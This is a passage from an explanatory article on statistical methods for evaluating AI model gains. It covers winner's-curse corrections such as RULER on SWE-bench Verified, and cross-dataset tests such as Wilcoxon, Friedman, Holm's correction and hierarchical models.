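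In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with its own target, which is the fairer comparison. The top score was off by only 0.22 points and gave as many correct verdicts as SIREN. The 0.22 figure probably understates the luck, because the calculation treats the observed scores as the true ones and so counts any luck already in them as ability. With the private noise assumed earlier, the winner's-curse formula gives an inflation of about 1 point for ten equally good candidates and 1,200 questions. Both estimates are modest because the pools are large and the shortlists are short.

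A developer who plans to deploy the top candidate should therefore choose a much smaller τ or use the third method in the table. With τ at 0.01, a candidate 2 points ahead of another gets about seven times its weight. However, a smaller τ also makes the uncertainty estimate less reliable near ties.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions. Nested cross-validation required 20 complete searches, whose winners averaged 32.4% on the questions set aside. SIREN's estimate averaged 32.7%. In a separate experiment with repeated searches, SIREN's weighting rule performed similarly to the searches' own winners. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, so the two could still differ by more than a typical gain from tuning.

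### RULER

RULER, the method behind the SWE-bench Verified estimate given earlier, needs no fresh items. Xu and colleagues designed it for leaderboards, where anyone with the task-by-task results can apply it. For the 500 tasks and 173 systems of SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each one.
2. Rank the systems on this smaller benchmark. Take the top system's score there and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
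3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

We can calculate how far the winner's score in each small benchmark exceeds its true performance by treating its score on the full 500 tasks as the true one. The real leader's excess is unknown because there is no such fuller score to compare it with. In the small benchmarks, the excess for first place averaged about 1.5 points, which step 4 reduces to 1.1. Because two systems tied for first place, RULER gave both the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.9 points.

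Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has makes the correction more accurate when the leaders are close. The observed gaps between them are partly luck, but resampling reproduces them as if they were real. Smaller resamples are noisier, so near-ties behave more like ties. In simulations modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, reduced this error to 0.46 points, and RULER reduced it to 0.21.

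Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one source, and that systems fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between groups. When these assumptions don't hold, RULER can correct too much. In a simulation with two systems 10 points apart, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points.

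To test RULER's correction on real data, researchers split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times, ranked the systems on one half, and rescored them on the other. For the top system, the correction reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap fell from 1.96 to 0.18. Results were less consistent on small benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the gap fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points. On the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, RULER overcorrected by 1.6 points.

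Removing the average bias also doesn't make an individual score precise. In the SWE-bench simulations, it reduced the typical error of the winner's score only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise.

### The audit of 14 benchmarks

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The table shows six of them. The leading group contains the systems that the data can't clearly separate from the leader.

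| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Systems in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
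| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The retail and telecom benchmarks have the same numbers of tasks and systems as each other, but the correction is 2.2 points for retail and 0.2 for telecom. The telecom correction is smaller because the leading system is well ahead of its rivals, so luck had little effect on which system ranked first.

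Seven of the 13 records set on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous best score by less than the 0.9-point correction. Those seven may still reflect real progress. The previous record was also a top score, so it was probably inflated too, and much of the inflation cancels when we subtract one record from the other. A paired comparison of the two systems is a more direct test. If their outcomes differ on 10% of the 500 tasks, the noise in the difference is about 1.4 points, so a typical increase of 0.8 points is weak evidence of progress even without the correction.

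The size of the correction also depends on how many tasks RULER draws. Xu and colleagues used *n*^0.9 tasks, where *n* is the number in the benchmark, and they know of no generally valid rule for choosing the exponent. With an exponent of 0.4, the first-place correction on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.9 points instead of 1.1. On every benchmark, 0.9 gave the smallest correction of the exponents they tried, so the audit may understate how much luck raised the top score where the leaders are close.

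A developer with stored results for 16 configurations on 400 questions could use RULER in the same way, drawing 219 questions each time. Nobody selected the baseline for its score, so the correction to the winner's score also applies to the winner's gain over the baseline. But the 16 configurations must not depend on the questions. If a model wrote its instructions after reading failures on those 400 questions, resampling can't reveal the overfitting, because the resamples contain the same questions. SIREN avoids this problem because the search hasn't used its pool.

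### Hidden attempts, leaked items and the wrong benchmark

RULER can correct only for the attempts in its table. Suppose a developer tries 64 equally useless configurations but keeps results for only the winner and 15 others. In the earlier example, the best of 64 shows a gain of about 2.6 points, but correcting for 16 attempts removes only about 2. A held-out set avoids this problem because attempts on other items don't inflate its score. But it can't correct for unpublished results. If five teams each test a useless method on their own 200 held-out questions and only the one with the largest gain reports its result, the published gain will average about 2.6 points.

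None of these methods corrects for leaked items, because a model that has memorized some of the answers scores too high on every split and resample that contains them. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Lowering the top score from 79.2% to 78.3% fixes neither the leaks nor the faulty tests.

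A corrected score still measures performance only on the kind of task in the benchmark. For example, in Churchill's study of memory systems, better recall came with no measured gain in user satisfaction, and resampling the study's questions couldn't have revealed this.

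## How do evaluators judge a gain across several datasets?

A real gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another, so developers who want to make a broader claim test the configuration on several datasets.

Suppose a developer tunes a model on one dataset and picks the configuration that scores highest there, a gain of 4.0 points. On seven other datasets, the same configuration gains 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 1.0, −0.6 and 0.2 points. The average over all eight is 0.85 points, but the tuning dataset contributes 4.0 of the 6.8 total points. The average over the other seven is 0.40 points, which is a better guide to the gain on a new dataset.

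### Freezing the configuration

The 0.40 is a fair estimate only if the developer fixed the configuration, baseline, scoring code, list of datasets and method of summarizing the results before scoring any of the seven datasets. A developer who shortens the passages after seeing the −0.6 has turned that dataset into a selection set. Dropping the dataset from the list would also bias the average.

The winner's curse affects averages as well as single scores. Suppose the developer had tried 16 useless configurations on the seven datasets and kept the one with the highest average. The gains in the example have a standard deviation of 0.67 points across datasets. If each useless configuration's gains varied that much, independently of the others, its average over the seven datasets would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The best of the 16 would have an average gain of about 0.45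 points, slightly more than the 0.40 in the example.

Developers sometimes have good reason to retune for each dataset, and the comparison can still be fair if they freeze the tuning procedure, for example "try these 16 configurations on 100 development questions and keep the best". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. When the method includes such a rule, the measured gain reflects the whole procedure, including the tuning, so developers should give the baseline the same amount of tuning.

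Researchers can also decide in advance what will count as success. *SHELF* (2026) tests whether its artificial benchmark for library-catalog tasks ranks models in the same order as two real collections. The researchers already knew that the rankings agreed fairly well on classification, but they set a pass rule before running the three other kinds of task. A kind of task would pass if its rank correlation with both collections was at least 0.6 and clearly above zero, and at least three of the four kinds had to pass.

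A method that looks promising on the datasets used to develop it may show no clear gain on others. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a rule for choosing an image classifier's hyperparameters when it will face an unfamiliar kind of image. The usual rule keeps the configuration that scores best on held-out images of the familiar kinds. Zaveri's rule takes the top 16 configurations by that measure, then picks the one that scores highest and most evenly on kinds of image left out of training. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, froze it, and tested it on two others containing 14 kinds of image. Zaveri's rule gained 0.097 points on average over the usual rule, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and did worse on nine of the 14 kinds.

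The new rule won five times and lost three when it picked a configuration that the usual measure had ranked second to eighth, but it lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth or lower. Restricting the rule to the top eight would probably have improved its results on the same datasets. As Zaveri points out, though, the restriction would then be based on those data, so only new datasets could test it fairly.

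### Leave-one-dataset-out selection

A developer with eight datasets may not want to tune on only one of them. Leave-one-dataset-out selection uses all eight, in the same way that nested cross-validation uses groups of questions. With 16 configurations, it works like this:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Score all 16 configurations on the other seven and average each configuration's gains.
3. Take the configuration with the highest average and measure its gain on the dataset set aside.
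4. Do the same for each of the other datasets, which gives eight held-out gains.
5. Choose the configuration to deploy by its average over all eight.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, recommend this procedure for programs that detect changes in a data stream. Researchers in that field often tune a program on the dataset they use to evaluate it.

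As in nested cross-validation, the average of the eight held-out gains estimates the gain from the selection procedure, not from any single configuration. The eight gains are not fully independent because any two rounds share six of their seven selection datasets.

The estimate assumes that the new dataset comes from the same broad population as the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption for a closely related method that leaves out one domain at a time. Gains on eight sets of questions about English Wikipedia would therefore be a poor basis for predicting the gain on Spanish contracts.

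Near-copies of a dataset have to stay on the same side of the split between training and testing, or a configuration chosen on one copy will get an easy test on another. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) describes a program that predicts which training settings will suit a language model and a dataset. Its developers trained it on nine datasets and tested it on a tenth, counting several samples from one dataset as a single dataset. When they tuned the program, they looked at both its average score across datasets and its lowest, so that good results on most datasets couldn't hide a failure on one.

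With few datasets, the procedure can still lead to a bad choice. Zaveri used it to choose among ten selection rules on four image datasets. Compared with the usual rule, the held-out effects were −1.857, 0.204, 0.205 and −0.251 points, an average of −0.425. This was not a clean test, because Zaveri had already studied all four datasets, but it shows that a rule that looks good on three datasets can lose almost 2 points on a fourth.

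### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

An average gain of 0.40 points over seven datasets could be luck. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods across several datasets. The test treats each dataset as one observation, so the sample size here is seven, however many questions each dataset contains.

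The test ranks the seven changes by size, ignoring their signs. In the example, 0.2 gets rank 1, −0.3 gets rank 2, and so on up to 1.2, which gets rank 7. The two losses have ranks 2 and 4, which add up to 6, while the gains' ranks add up to 22. If the configuration were no better or worse than the baseline, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. There are 128 possible combinations of seven signs, and in 14 of them the losses' ranks add up to 6 or less. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 28 out of 128, or a p-value of 0.22.

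If the developer also includes the dataset used for tuning, its gain of 4.0 gets rank 8, and the losses' ranks still add up to 6. There are still only 14 ways to get a sum that low, but now out of 256, so the p-value falls to 0.11. The developer has halved the p-value by adding a dataset on which the tuning made a gain almost certain. A gain of 1.3 or 40 points would have given the same p-value, because it would also have received rank 8.

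Neither p-value is below 0.05, but with so few datasets the test can detect only a very consistent gain. With seven datasets, the result is significant only if there are no losses, or a single loss that is the smallest or second-smallest change. With five, the result can't be significant, because even five gains out of five give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Six gains out of six give 0.031, so a developer who plans to use this test needs at least six datasets.

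Demšar also describes the simpler sign test, which counts only wins and losses. The test's published table lists five wins out of five as significant at the two-sided 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is again 0.0625. The table's thresholds seem to be for a one-sided test.

A test that uses the size of the changes can give stronger evidence of a gain than one that only counts wins. Demšar compared two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version tuned a setting on the training data, and the other left it fixed. Tuning helped on ten datasets, hurt on two and made no difference on two. Splitting the ties gives 11 wins out of 14, and the sign test's exact p-value is 0.057. The Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size, gives a p-value of about 0.01 because the two losses were small.

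A t-test on the average gain uses even more information, but Demšar advises against it for most collections of datasets. One extreme result can dominate the average, and a point gained at 95% accuracy may not be comparable to a point gained at 40%. The Wilcoxon test is less sensitive to both problems, but it gives a dataset with 50 questions the same weight as one with 5,000.

### The Friedman test

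When there are more than two configurations, running a Wilcoxon test on every pair would produce false discoveries. The Friedman test starts by asking whether the configurations differ at all. It ranks them within each dataset and averages the ranks. With *N* datasets, *k* configurations and average ranks *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the statistic is

χ² = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [*R*₁² + … + *R*ₖ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

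Demšar applied the Friedman test to four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. The untuned version had an average rank of 3.14, and the three tuned versions had 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. All four would average 2.5 if they were equally good. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, and the differences in rank are significant under a refined version of the test.

The next step is to find out which versions differ, and the answer depends on how many comparisons the researcher makes. If we compare all six pairs, two average ranks must be at least 1.25 apart to differ significantly, and the largest gap is only 1.18. If we test only whether each tuned version beats the untuned one, there are three comparisons, and two are significant. Developers usually care most about the comparison with the baseline, so they should commit to it beforehand to gain the extra sensitivity.

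A developer who picks the configuration with the best average rank still needs other datasets to measure how much it helps.

### Counting the datasets with a real gain

A developer may also want to know which datasets benefit. Running a paired comparison of the answers on each dataset and counting the p-values below 0.05 is more likely to produce a false positive as the number of datasets grows. If the knowledge were useless everywhere, at least one of seven independent datasets would still pass about 30% of the time, and at least one of 100 would pass 99.4% of the time.

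Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend Holm's correction for identifying which datasets show a real gain. It compares the smallest of *N* p-values with 0.05/*N*, the next with 0.05/(*N* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If four datasets have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first two count as gains, because 0.03 is above the third threshold of 0.025.

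| p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Gain established |
| 0.012 | 0.0167 | Gain established |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | Not established, so the procedure stops |
| 0.2 | – | Not tested |

With Holm's correction, evaluators can claim a gain on two datasets, while a plain count would give three. The correction keeps the chance of wrongly claiming a gain on even one dataset at or below 5%, whether or not the datasets are related.

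If the datasets are independent, Dror and colleagues suggest a more sensitive approach based on Fisher's method for combining p-values. It estimates only how many datasets have a real gain. To test whether at least three of the four do, the developer sets aside the two smallest p-values and combines the others, 0.03 and 0.2. The combined p-value is 0.037, so the developer can claim a real gain on at least three datasets, but can't say with the same confidence which dataset is the third.

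Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analyzing sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two of the differences had p-values below 0.05. With Holm's correction, they could identify one dataset on which Mate was better, while with Fisher's method they could conclude that it was better on at least five. Demšar warns against ignoring wins that aren't individually significant, because a method that wins narrowly on 1,000 datasets out of 1,000 is clearly better. Even Mate's seven wins out of seven have a p-value of 0.016 by the sign test.

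A count of datasets with significant gains should use one-sided p-values, so that it doesn't include significant losses. Dror and colleagues report that, after Holm's correction, MIMICK, a model for labeling parts of speech, beats an earlier model in six languages. In their table, MIMICK has the lower accuracy in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values apparently came from a two-sided test, so the six results are better read as three gains and three losses.

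### The average gain and its spread

None of these tests estimates how much the gain varies from one dataset to another. A random-effects model, also called a hierarchical model, does. It treats the true gain on each dataset as a draw from a wider population of datasets, so that

variance of measured gains = variance of true gains + variance of the noise

In the example, the seven measured gains have a variance of 0.45. Suppose each dataset has 4,000 questions, and the configuration and the baseline have different outcomes on 10% of them. The noise in each gain then has a variance of 0.25. This leaves a variance of 0.20 for the true gains, which is a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The average gain is 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.25 points and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.0 points.

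The true gain on the next dataset is more uncertain than the average gain, because gains vary from one dataset to another. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.7 points, and the chance that the configuration helps on that dataset is a little over three quarters.

The model also shrinks each measured gain toward the average, as in the correction for the winner's curse. True differences make up 0.20 of the 0.45, or 44%, so the gain of 1.2 points shrinks to about 0.76 and the loss of 0.6 shrinks to almost zero. A developer who switched the knowledge off for the dataset with the loss would probably be reacting to noise.

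With only 1,000 questions per dataset, the noise in each gain would have a standard deviation of 1 point, more than the 0.67-point standard deviation of the observed gains. The estimated variance of the true gains would then be zero. The knowledge could still help more on some datasets than on others, but the data would be too noisy to show it.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller version of this approach. It allows for different amounts of noise in each dataset and replaces the bell curve with a distribution less affected by unusual datasets. It also estimates the probability that two methods are practically equivalent, which by default means less than 1 point apart. In the example with 4,000 questions, the next dataset's true gain has roughly an 85% chance of being within 1 point of zero.

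The Wilcoxon test can't support a conclusion like that, because a high p-value may just mean there were too few datasets. Corani and colleagues also object that, with enough datasets, even a trivially small difference will be significant on the test. But their own conclusion depends on the 1-point range, which is too wide for a developer choosing between retrieval settings half a point apart.

Some AI evaluations already use models that pool information between tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared beginners who had a language model with beginners who had only the internet. The researchers fitted some statistical models that treated five laboratory tasks separately and others that pooled information between them. It is hard to estimate from five tasks how much the effect varies between tasks, so the pooled estimates depend partly on what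 the researchers assumed about that variation.

### The benchmark lottery

All of these methods take the list of datasets as given. Suppose a developer had reported only four of the seven gains in the example. There are 35 ways to choose four, and the average gain ranges from −0.05 to 0.88 points. It is positive in 34 of the 35, so the choice would rarely turn the average gain into a loss, but it could more than double the gain.

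Dehghani and colleagues studied how the choice of tasks changes model rankings in established benchmark suites. They ranked 55 models on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. In VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, a different model won each of the three task categories. In Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any individual task.

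Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the same design, so some of these changes at the top of the ranking were probably noise between models that perform about equally well. The study counts changes in the ranking without separating noise from real differences between tasks.

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The study compared 20 approaches to question answering, published between 2016 and 2020, on 32 benchmarks. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of approaches that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

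| Compared with SQuAD | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 96 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 94 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.84 | 92 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 89 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvements in their study hold broadly across question-answering datasets, even though researchers had concentrated on a few benchmarks. They compared SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with datasets that differ from it in many ways. For example, NewsQA uses news articles, and DROP requires arithmetic. Cutting SQuAD's training set from 88,000 examples to 20,000 barely changed the ranking of models, and some automatically generated fill-in-the-blank tests also produced a similar ranking. The main exception was bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles about a toy world.

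The 20 approaches covered four years of rapid progress, so many of the gaps between them were large and easy to detect. Liu and colleagues also retrained every approach on each benchmark, so their result supports reusing a method more than reusing a finished system. They note that a model trained only on SQuAD does poorly elsewhere. Keeping a frozen set of skills or passages is closer to reusing a finished system, so the result supports it less.

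*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) helps reconcile the two studies. It rescored language models on five benchmarks, using only questions that did not favor one family of models over another. The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones (τ between 0.90 and 0.95). But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of cross-family pairs that had scored within 1 point of each other switched order. Random selections of questions with the same mix of topics and difficulty caused far fewer switches.

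*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several evaluation conditions and found that the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved. Noise alone would produce some of this pattern, because a model in the middle has others with similar scores both above and below it. *RankShift* (2026) cites a study of gene-network benchmarks in which between 0% and 32.1% of pairs swapped order, depending on which part of the evaluation changed.

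Large differences usually persist when the benchmark changes, but small ones, like those between most configurations of extra knowledge, often don't. A benchmark gain compares two versions of the same model, which removes some of this instability. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing the mix of questions changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. If a new mix lowers the baseline's and the configuration's scores equally, the gain stays the same.

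Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from how familiar the models are with each task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. The rankings agreed much more closely after every model had adapted to each task.

*STRABLE* (2026) shows mathematically that agreement between two suites of equal size also depends on how many datasets each contains. Suppose a configuration's true average gain is 0.40 points, and its measured gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.67 points. Two independent suites of three datasets each would agree on whether it helps about 74% of the time. With seven datasets each, they would agree about 89% of the time.

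*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a stability score that measures how well rankings agree across repeated samples of a benchmark's questions. A developer could use this score to check for noise, but a benchmark can rank models consistently and still disagree with every other benchmark.

### Related datasets

Every calculation so far has treated the seven datasets as independent evidence. Suppose the three with the largest gains (1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points) all draw on the same Wikipedia articles. If we count them as one dataset with a gain of 1.0, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.16, and the Wilcoxon p-value rises from 0.22 to 0.81. With five datasets, the test could not have reached significance whatever their gains.

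Counting significant gains can also mislead when the datasets overlap. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, about two thirds of them correlated. Fisher's method wrongly detected at least one gain in 23.4% of runs, far above the intended 5%, while the stricter method that matches Holm's correction did so in 4.6%. In one of their real comparisons, each set of product reviews served as the test set for three of the 12 tests. A plain count gave ten significant results, and Holm's correction left six. The SHELF team similarly calls its four kinds of task "not four independent validations".

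One remedy is to give related benchmarks less weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected published scores on 148 benchmarks and then added copies of some of them. With equal weights, the copies moved models by an average of 1.95 ranking places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63, but this weighting did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on other benchmarks. Similar descriptions don't prove that two benchmarks share questions, so a developer still has to check where each dataset came from.

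### Suites that favor a method

Developers can tune on a whole suite of datasets as easily as on one. If they try many configurations and report the best average over a public suite, none of the suite's datasets is held out.

The people who assemble a suite can also bias it. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) examined TabZilla, a suite of 36 datasets that its creators chose from 196 using earlier test results. Those results came from a tuning method that often missed the best settings, so the choice of datasets may be flawed too. In Liu and colleagues' study, ReCoRD agreed less well with other benchmarks, probably because its creators had removed every question that one strong older model could answer. This made weaker models look worse on ReCoRD than on other benchmarks.

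A suite can also be narrower than its name suggests. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, which its creators presented as a general test of language understanding, require comparing two or more pieces of text. This favors models designed for such comparisons. Similarly, a suite of mostly Wikipedia questions would favor a configuration that retrieves Wikipedia passages.

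### Averages that hide losses

A small average can hide large gains and losses. In Zaveri's test of the frozen rule, the average gain was 0.097 points, but results improved by 2.7 points on one kind of image and fell by 4.3 on another. Whether the average is a gain or a loss also depends on the weights. Zaveri weighted the two datasets equally, although one contained four kinds of image and the other ten. Weighting all 14 kinds equally would turn the gain into a loss of about 0.05 points.

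Weighting every dataset equally suits a claim about new datasets, while a company should weight each kind of question by how often its users ask it. In either case, the developer should choose the weights before seeing the results and report the gain on each dataset alongside the average.

Evaluators can also wrongly dismiss a gain because it is confined to one domain. Suppose adding a database of drug interactions raises a model's score by 6 points on a medical dataset and doesn't change it on six others. The average gain is 0.86 points, which doesn't match the result on any of the seven datasets, and a Wilcoxon test across them shows no significant difference. Testing each dataset separately with Holm's correction can detect the medical gain if that dataset has enough questions. The developer should then test the database on a second medical dataset, because picking out the domain with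 the largest gain introduces selection bias. If the score rises there too, the system could use the database for medical questions only.

The 4.0-point gain in the original example could be a case like this, or it could be mostly luck. A gain of about 3.5 points on new questions from the tuning dataset would suggest that the configuration suits that dataset, while a gain of about 0.5 would suggest that most of the 4.0 came from selection. The table lists this and other common patterns, assuming that the developer froze the configuration before scoring the other datasets.

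| Pattern of results | Likeliest explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain on the selection items, little on new items from the same dataset | Luck in selection | A larger selection set |
| Gain holds on new items from the tuned dataset but not on other datasets | The configuration suits that dataset's subject, format or grader | Another dataset on the same subject in a different format |
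| Large gain on the tuned dataset, smaller gains on nearly all the others | A real general benefit, plus luck or a special fit to the tuned dataset | More independent datasets, to measure the average gain |
| Gains only on datasets with the same answer format | The configuration helps with the format | The same questions in another format |
| Gains only on datasets with a common source | Shared content, or leaked questions | New questions from a different source |
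| Gains on some datasets and losses on others, both larger than the noise | The benefit depends on the domain | A frozen rule for when to use the knowledge, tested on new datasets |
| Average near zero, with no more spread than noise would cause | Little effect, or too few questions to detect one | More questions per dataset |
| Gains on nearly every dataset, but equally large with placebo knowledge | Extra length, computation or tuning | A baseline with the same budget |
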